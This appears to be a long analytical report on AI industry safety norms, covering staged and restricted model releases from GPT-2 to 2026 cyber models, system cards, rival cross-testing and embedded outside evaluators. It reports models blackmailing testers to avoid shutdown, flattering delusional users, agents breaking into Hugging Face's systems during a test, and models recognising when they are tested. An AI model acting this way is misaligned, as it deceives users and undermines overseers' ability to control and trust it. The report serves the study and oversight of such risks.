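OpenAI's technical lead explains little of why other developers followed its example, since most of them could build something comparable themselves at the time. GPT-2 set records at predicting text, but OpenAI admitted that the model scored far below the best systems at answering questions, summarising and translating. By August the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the one OpenAI was still withholding.

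### Publicity, or a useful precedent?

Some critics thought that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and the announcement did end with an invitation to apply for jobs. OpenAI was also not selling GPT-2, so withholding it cost the company little revenue and was weak evidence of real concern. But a company interested only in headlines would not have needed to spend nine months working with outside researchers and publishing their findings, including some that made the model look less dangerous than the news coverage had.

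The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, made a more careful case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He focused on the arguments for publishing because he thought they had received too little thoughtful attention. He did not claim to know whether OpenAI had been wrong, and he agreed that judging possible misuse required people from several fields.

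The most practical objection was that secrecy slowed work on detecting machine-written text. On a website with a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, a detector that classifies 95% of each kind correctly would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by real people. About five out of six flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought a usable detector needed an accuracy of 99.9% or more, but its own best one caught about 95% of the largest model's text.

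OpenAI also found that detectors improved when they were trained on text from larger models, which put outsiders without those models at a disadvantage. In May, after three months, it reduced that disadvantage by publishing roughly 250,000 samples for each model and setting. But adapting a model to a new subject made its text harder to detect, and until November only OpenAI's partners could study this effect in the largest version of GPT-2. The critics were right that withholding hindered this research. There was no strong sign that anybody was misusing GPT-2, though, so the lost time probably did little damage, and it is hard to show that the delay prevented any.

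OpenAI's defenders cared more about the precedent that withholding the model might set. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, answered the common comparison with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. It argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers weighed misuse before release.

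OpenAI had said in February that it wanted to start a debate about publication norms, and in that respect the experiment worked. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies and civil-society groups, hosted a discussion with OpenAI and then began a project on publication norms. DeepMind discussed the question in its own work, and researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere proposed release practices for synthetic media. OpenAI was much less successful in getting people to agree on a norm.

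### Access through an interface

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, differently, offering access in June 2020 through an application programming interface (API), which lets software use a program on another computer. Customers send text to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs, and get text back, so the weights (the trained parameters) never leave the company.

Offering a model through an interface gives the developer control that staging does not. Once anyone has a copy of the weights, the developer can't take it back or see what they do with it. With an interface, the developer can check who its customers are, block certain requests, add safeguards later and cut off people who break the rules. Toby Shevlane, who studied the governance of AI at Oxford, later called this "structured access". Like staging, it can't stop other developers from releasing similar models, and some eventually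 published open-weight models built to replicate GPT-3.

When OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an interface instead of releasing the model itself, it gave three reasons. Sales would help pay for its research, the model was too large for most organisations to run themselves, and the company could respond to misuse more easily.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 is consistent with both caution and commercial interest. It kept a waiting list for the API until November 2021 and reviewed customers' applications before they launched, which cost it sales. It also licensed the model to Microsoft, its largest investor, in September 2020, so a commercial deal determined who got access beyond the API.

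Revenue better explains why interfaces became the industry's default. In terms of the copying condition, b ≥ c + s, selling access through an interface brings in money and gives nothing away to competitors, so a company will do this even if it isn't worried about misuse. Software companies had been renting out programs over the internet for years before GPT-3, and AI developers could have copied them as easily as they could have copied OpenAI. AI21 Labs, which had matched OpenAI's limit on size in 2019, sold access to its own large model through an interface in 2021.

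By 2026 the leading companies ran their best models on servers they controlled and already had accounts, payment details and usage records for their customers. A company that wanted to give one group more access than another could use this existing system. The arrangement could therefore matter for safety even if companies had adopted it for other reasons.

### The restricted releases of 2026

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. People who prove their identity get more capable security tools, and only those in the highest tier get the most permissive ones. In April OpenAI expanded the programme from a small pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

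On 7 April Anthropic went further and withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, described it as a general-purpose model similar to the existing Claude Opus 4.6, so the restriction also covered many harmless uses. Through an initiative called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access first to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

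Anthropic said it limited access to Mythos Preview because the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected others to have the same ability before long, perhaps including people who would not use it safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was concerned the model made large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

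By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. Later the company settled on selling one model under two names. mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, explains that Fable 5.1, which went on general sale in September, refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology or passes them to another Claude model. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic kept both names for its 5.2 models in November.

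OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's capabilities rather than the whole model. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it judged that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. These capabilities made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach the level that the company's safety framework calls Critical.

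The public would get Astra with stronger safeguards. With these, it refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help in OpenAI's tests, up from 59% for the previous model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the advanced features at first. Vetted defenders would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI attributed these decisions to its own framework and to a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The company did not mention Mythos or any other company's restrictions.

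Google was the last to release a cybersecurity model with restricted access. In April one of its executives said customers shouldn't expect a separate cybersecurity version of Gemini (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*). On 21 July Google DeepMind (2026) launched one, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, and offered it only to governments and trusted partners because attackers could use it too. In September Google turned this pilot into the Fairwind Program, with more than 650 partners.

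Google released its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to the same programme first. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September, but ordinary customers still had to wait. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google's reasons were that releasing such capabilities safely required phases and that it was still adjusting the safeguards. Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini, said in an interview relayed by Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* that this order got the model to defenders as soon as possible.

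The wait ended after 13 days, on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google also opened Fairwind to hundreds more partners, who get a version without the cyber safeguards, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
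| What the company restricted | The whole model | Advanced cybersecurity abilities | The whole model for 13 days, then the version without cyber safeguards |
| First outside users | About 50 organisations | A small group of testers | Partners in Fairwind |
| What the public got | Later models with safeguards | Astra with safeguards | Argon with safeguards |

### Did they copy each other?

If other developers copied this approach, they rarely admitted it. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced Google's Fairwind without naming a rival, though it contrasted Fairwind's small, cheap model with "enormous frontier models" that are expensive to run. Fairwind still closely resembles Glasswing, which Google knew first-hand as a launch partner. Both programmes give vetted defenders early access so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them.

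Google's change of mind between April and July also suggests that it was responding to Anthropic. But Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, presented the July model as a way for Google to close the gap with Mythos in automated code defence. On that reading, Google was trying to match a successful product and win Anthropic's customers, and it copied the restriction as part of that effort.

OpenAI was already vetting users in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it can't have got the idea from Anthropic's example. That example may have encouraged OpenAI to expand the vetting in April.

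OpenAI had already shared its largest models with selected partners in 2019 while withholding them from everyone else, and it pointed to cybersecurity as a field with long experience of deciding what to publish. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw privately and give it time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. Glasswing extends this practice from single flaws to a model that can find thousands of them.

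Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark signed the GPT-2 announcement and later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it therefore had leaders who had taken part in withholding GPT-2. OpenAI may have influenced this practice more through these former employees than through its position in the market.

Each company also had its own reason to restrict access. All three had models that could find serious flaws in real software, the Hugging Face break-in had shown how badly a test could go wrong, and Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. Three careful companies with such models might have reached similar decisions independently.

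Their practices also differed. Anthropic began by giving access to about 50 organisations, while OpenAI wanted broad access for anyone it could verify and wrote in a policy plan of "democratizing access" to defensive tools. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* has strict written terms, which require background checks on organisations, limit use to internal security teams and forbid partners to share or resell access. But applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, so the programme also brings in customers.

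Google kept the version of Argon without safeguards restricted after the 13 days ended. That matters more than the length of the period, which could look like dilution because few organisations can find and repair their most serious flaws in two weeks. The protection this gives depends on the public version's safeguards, because if users can get around them, all three companies have in effect released the abilities they meant to reserve.

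### Why restriction was easier in 2026

Anthropic could demonstrate the danger in 2026 much more easily than OpenAI could in 2019, because it could show software makers the flaws in their own products. OpenAI had warned of a flood of fake text that had not arrived, and nine months later it still had no strong evidence of one.

Defenders could also use the time to repair software flaws. Those repairs last, so each month of early access does some good even if a competitor then publishes an equally capable model. This matters because Anthropic's lead was short. By Transformer's estimate, GPT-5.5 had roughly matched Mythos at cyberattacks within the month. Delay did less to protect people from machine-written articles, because nobody could fix the public's tendency to believe plausible ones, and detectors built on one model might fail on the next.

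In 2019, two graduates with $50,000 of computing could undo OpenAI's plan to withhold a model. By 2026, only a handful of companies could train a model like Mythos, and the nearest ones were also restricting access to cyber capabilities. If each group has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that all of them hold back rises from 12% with 20 groups to 73% with three. The advantage of having fewer groups lasts only until developers who publish their models' weights catch up.

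The Glasswing restrictions also took less away from other people than OpenAI's had in 2019. Researchers then expected to receive the model behind a published result, and OpenAI broke that custom. By 2026 the leading companies had kept their weights private for years, so researchers outside Glasswing lost only early access to a product.

Most of all, companies no longer gave up much by restricting access. OpenAI could sell Astra to the public and reserve a few abilities, Google could open Argon after two weeks, and Anthropic could sell Fable alongside Mythos. Partners who used the restricted versions were often large customers already. Rivals had little to gain from refusing to do the same, which keeps s small, and a good deal to lose if criminals used their model.

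Being ahead mattered mainly because the most capable developers faced the problem first and had to find an answer, which the others could then see. That answer spread once it required little sacrifice and worked for companies that were behind. None of the three companies has yet shown that it would withhold a model from the public for long if it had no safer version ready to sell and a rival was about to release its own.

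## Evaluation: publishing safety tests and admitting outside evaluators

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each relied mainly on their own tests to decide how far to restrict a model. Outsiders can check such a decision only if the company publishes the tests or lets someone else run them. Developers have published test results alongside new models for years, with some lapses. Letting outsiders work inside the company is much newer. Anthropic promised it in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic.

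### From model cards to system cards

The safety report began as an academic proposal about fairness. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, called for every trained model to come with a short document explaining its purpose, what data went into it and how well it worked. They were mostly concerned with models that do well on average but badly for some groups of people. One of their two sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates for men and women and for younger and older people.

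OpenAI published a brief model card for GPT-2. In April 2022 it wrote a longer document for its image generator, DALL·E 2, and called it a system card. The new name made sense because the risk to the public depends on the filters, rules and monitoring around a model as well as on the model itself.

GPT-4's system card, published in March 2023, ran to about 60 pages and became the pattern for those of later large language models. OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, and the card showed harmful answers from an early version beside the finished model's answers. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and found it ineffective at this.

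OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report that contained the card, citing competition and safety. Mitchell's template had included a description of the training data, so OpenAI dropped part of the original practice while expanding the rest.

GPT-4 had a wide lead when OpenAI published its system card, and within two years Anthropic and Google were publishing similar reports with their main models. This is one of the best examples of a leader setting a norm, but the White House may also have influenced them. In July 2023 it got seven companies, including these three, to promise public reports on what their new models could and could not do. The officials may well have had GPT-4's system card in mind, in which case OpenAI's example worked partly through them.

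### Three missing reports in 2025

Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published no model card with it. Google's Tulsee Doshi told TechCrunch that the company had not published one because the release was experimental. The card that Google published on 16 April was about six pages long and contained little on dangerous capabilities. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group in Washington, called it meagre and saw signs of a race to the bottom. Google published a fuller account later that month. In August, some 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

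OpenAI released o3 on 16 April too, and retook the lead. So the most capable model available had no safety report for almost all of Google's short lead.

Two days before that, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a system card. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that system cards were the industry's main way of describing its safety tests, though he acknowledged that they were voluntary. In May OpenAI partly made up for the missing system card by opening a web page of safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

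xAI (now SpaceXAI) disclosed the least at launch. It released Grok 4 on 9 July without publishing anything about safety tests, although an earlier version of Grok had been praising Hitler on X that same week. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

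These complaints are good evidence that a norm existed by 2025, since employees of rival companies were enforcing it in public and all three companies eventually published something. Companies that excused a model as "experimental" or "not a frontier model" were also conceding that they ought to report on their serious models, and claiming only that this one didn't count. But each company decides which of its models count, so such exceptions could exempt most of the models the norm is meant to cover.

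The dates are not evidence that the lapses spread from the leader. OpenAI skipped its card while Google's was missing, but it gave a different reason and did not mention Google. A simpler explanation is that each company wanted to launch quickly, and either the report was not ready or nobody thought it worth the work. A card published six weeks late can't help people who had to decide before then whether to use the model.

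### Why comparison puts pressure on companies

Readers can easily miss what a safety report leaves out if they don't compare it with others. When five reports are side by side, the one with no section on biological weapons is easy to notice. Comparison therefore makes dilution less attractive, because a company gains less from publishing a thin report.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, turns such comparisons into grades. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas. OpenAI came first in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and used a wider variety of outside testers. This looks a little like the race to the top Karnofsky hoped for, since a rival found its own way to do better.

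Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. The grades may have encouraged Meta to improve, though it could have improved for other reasons, and they evidently did not stop xAI from getting worse. A ranking puts pressure on a company only if the company, its customers or its recruits care about its position.

### How a card can say very little

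A disclosure can reveal almost nothing. Researchers at Stanford University grade developers on how open they are about their models, including how they obtained the training data. The system card for OpenAI's o3 lists publicly available information, information from partner companies, and information from users and human trainers as sources. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives this passage a score of zero. The passage is presumably true, but it would fit nearly any large language model.

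Test results can be just as uninformative when a card leaves out details such as the number of trials. Suppose a card reports only that a model never deceived its testers. If the company ran 100 trials, a model that deceives people in 3% of such situations would still pass all of them about one time in 20, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. If customers put that model in a million such situations a day, it would deceive them about 30,000 times daily. If the company ran 3,000 trials, a model would need a deception rate of about 0.1% to have the same chance of passing them all.

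Outside testing doesn't solve this if the testers have too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, five working days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio got four and reduced what it planned to assess. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

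Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. This problem will get worse as models improve. Addressing it takes evidence of how the model behaved when it had less reason to suspect a test, rather than a longer system card, and the company holds most of that evidence.

### Rivals test each other's models

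In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They relaxed some safeguards for the tests and published the results on 27 August. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*, the companies aimed to find what each other's internal evaluations had missed.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help testers who pretended to be planning something dangerous, such as making drugs or biological weapons. Models from both companies sometimes flattered users who held delusional beliefs, and some tried to blackmail people in contrived scenarios to avoid being shut down.

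OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On factual questions designed to elicit made-up answers, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more of the answers wrong. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models against some attempts to persuade them to break their safety rules.

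The most useful result was a weakness that a competitor found in GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier without a system card. An ordinary card might have reported the weakness at launch. Small differences between the scores mean little, however, because each company knew its own models best and had built its tests around them.

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted other developers to take up joint testing, but it does not seem to have become a regular practice, even between OpenAI and Anthropic. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken its terms of use, which forbid using Claude to develop competing products. Zaremba said this was unrelated to the joint tests, but it suggests why they are hard to repeat, because a company that opens its model to a rival's safety researchers has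 to trust them not to pass on what they learn.

### Why testers wanted to come inside

By 2025, outside testers commonly evaluated leading models before launch. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its testers. These groups tested early versions of o3 and the versions OpenAI was considering for release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots.

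Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, came to think that testing close to release was too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes three objections to such testing. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before the public can use it. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere a model runs, and nobody can learn that by questioning the model. Finally, models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

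The July attack on Hugging Face fits the first objection. It happened during an internal evaluation, so testing the finished product could not have prevented it.

METR's investigation of that attack showed what outsiders could learn on site and how much they depended on their host. According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in what OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that they had worried about deterring other companies from inviting investigators after an incident, and that this affected how they wrote and edited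 the report.

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot study that was less intrusive than embedding evaluators in a company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it examine their best internal models to study the risks such models pose inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the access included the models' raw chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined one of Anthropic's own risk reports, METR also had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. So when Anthropic promised embedded evaluators, it was extending an existing relationship, and three of its competitors had already worked with METR.

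### A pledge and a matching pledge

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the promise in an essay on 12 September 2026. He proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for anyone else.

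Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same promise that day and also used the phrase "employee-like access". This is much clearer evidence of influence than the restricted releases, in which the companies hardly mentioned each other. According to thezvi, Altman's pledge was a direct response to Anthropic's. But OpenAI was also under pressure over the Hugging Face attack, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) puts his promise in that context. Refusing to match Anthropic after such an incident would have looked terrible.

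Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI in capabilities at the time, so it did not need a clear lead to have this effect. It probably mattered more that the two companies compete for the same staff and customers, and that Amodei had offered something simple enough for Altman to accept in a sentence. OpenAI would not have to give anything up until it came to the contracts.

### Who controls the report

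The negotiations were mostly about what evaluators could publish. Amodei had written that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

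The companies feared that an evaluator who had seen how one developer trains its models could carry trade secrets to another. One idea under discussion was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time, which could be a serious constraint because the field has so few qualified people. METR, for example, now has work at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

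The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, if a new training method makes a model more likely to deceive its users, an evaluator can hardly explain the risk without revealing something about the method.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, that it routinely redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

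Evaluators had meanwhile set out minimum conditions in a public letter, asking for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The signatories included more than 200 researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether the letter influenced Anthropic, but the company softened its position after the letter appeared and before Reuters published its story. If the early October report is right, Anthropic came close to weakening its own pledge before any rival could do so.

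### What METR got at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six members. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

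Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes a statement from METR that its report would describe the limits of its access.

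These terms apply only to METR, which is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.

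The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, in mid-September, was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also helps Anthropic sell its products to large companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed this conflict of interest.

METR's independence is also in dispute. A few days after the pledge, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it could not be one, because METR is small, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, and the two organisations are socially close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

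The comparison with banking fails on authority, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor and the supervisor can order it to change, while METR can only publish. Publishing still has some value. In November, METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research alarmed many people in the field. An evaluator with friends at the company may hesitate to use harsh wording, but so might one that needs next year's contract. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products.

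In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raises a deeper worry about relying on evaluators' verdicts. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to use judgement, rather than apply rules everybody knows as a financial auditor does, and other researchers can't correct a mistaken judgement if they haven't seen the evidence. On this view, whether a developer can redact an evaluator's reasons matters much more than whether it can veto the conclusion.

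### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations, each with a separate task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest of the four engagements whose length OpenAI or its partners have disclosed. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the measures meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. They will look for signs of this in training, tests and OpenAI's internal use of the models, and ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

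METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring, subject to further agreement. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the tests OpenAI uses for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which develops tools for studying what happens inside a model, will help OpenAI monitor training and fix problems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

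Goodfire's role is hard to call an outside check. thezvi thought it looked a lot like contract work, and relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams have them | Selected models, data and documents for each agreed task; no access to internal Slack |
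| Duration | Ongoing, according to the September pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Choice of staff interviewed | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR | OpenAI selects whom Apollo may talk to; assessors can ask for others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute a redaction publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion; Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect on their conclusions |
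| Right to publish | METR needs no approval | Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Funding | METR takes no payment from AI companies, apart from free use of their products | METR as with Anthropic; Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |

Under one of OpenAI's rules, an evaluator can't publish what an employee tells it on the employee's word alone. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also restricts what Apollo can make public.

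An engineer whom OpenAI has not approved can't easily pass a tip to Apollo. Boise State Public Radio reports that if such a person approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people and can use a set process to get a company statement on what they have learned informally.

### Is OpenAI's version diluted?

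Many critics objected immediately. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read employees' Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones argued that an investigation can't be independent when its subject chooses the investigators and whom they speak to.

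Some of these critics have reasons to be hostile. Korbak had just lost his job at OpenAI, and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright. Transluce's view is more telling, because it accepted OpenAI's terms and hopes to be invited back. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Apollo was also careful, and called its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

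OpenAI's description of the programme is more modest than Altman's promise. The company offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". It told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September. Those commitments fall well short of what Altman had offered.

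This defence has some merit. Standards are lacking, and security is a fair reason for a company to begin with limited access, especially after OpenAI's difficult year. In some ways OpenAI's programme is also broader than Anthropic's. It brought in four organisations at once, and it has outsiders examining a major training run, which is part of what Amodei had asked for. Transluce's terms are also better than SecureBio's at Anthropic. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, and the unredacted version will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

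But the biggest gap is in the purpose of the assessments. Amodei wanted evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety promises and to report its incidents. As thezvi noted, none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether it keeps its promises. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack and wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". An assessor with a narrow question can answer it well and still miss that the company skipped a required test.

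OpenAI's version is weaker than what Altman promised on 12 September, as its own partner's description shows. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 with broader access, including information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. If it goes ahead on those terms, and METR gets the wider scope it asked for, "first phase" will have been an accurate description.

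Differences in risk partly explain the pattern. Announcing an embedded evaluator brings good publicity and has almost no downside. Letting one read the company's internal messages risks leaks, embarrassment and evidence for lawsuits, and California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the same week as the announcement. The public can easily see whether a company has admitted evaluators, but has to read closely to find out what they may look at. This time some readers did, partly because the assessors had insisted on the right to describe the limits on their access. Transluce will also list the requests that OpenAI turned down. Such disclosure makes it harder for a company to pass off narrow access as broad, and the right to disclose seems easier for evaluators to win than the access itself.

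Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, thinks evaluators will never get good terms by asking, because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws to require outside evaluations and specify their extent. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a partial counterexample, since METR got better terms in October than the company had reportedly been offering at the start of the month. But the agreement still depends on Anthropic's consent, which the company can withdraw.

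### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the three other large American developers, have made a weaker promise. They signed the White House accord, which commits them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify how to conduct the reviews. A company could keep that promise by hiring a firm to read documents the company itself selected.

Google and Meta had already taken part in METR's pilot study in the spring, months before Amodei's essay, so they were not following his pledge. SpaceXAI did not take part. It is unclear whether any of the three had gone beyond the accord by December 2026 and given outsiders a desk, a laptop and the freedom to publish. Altman answered Amodei within a day, but he also had to answer for the Hugging Face attack, and Google and Meta have been under less pressure of that kind.

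## Written safety frameworks and the promise to pause

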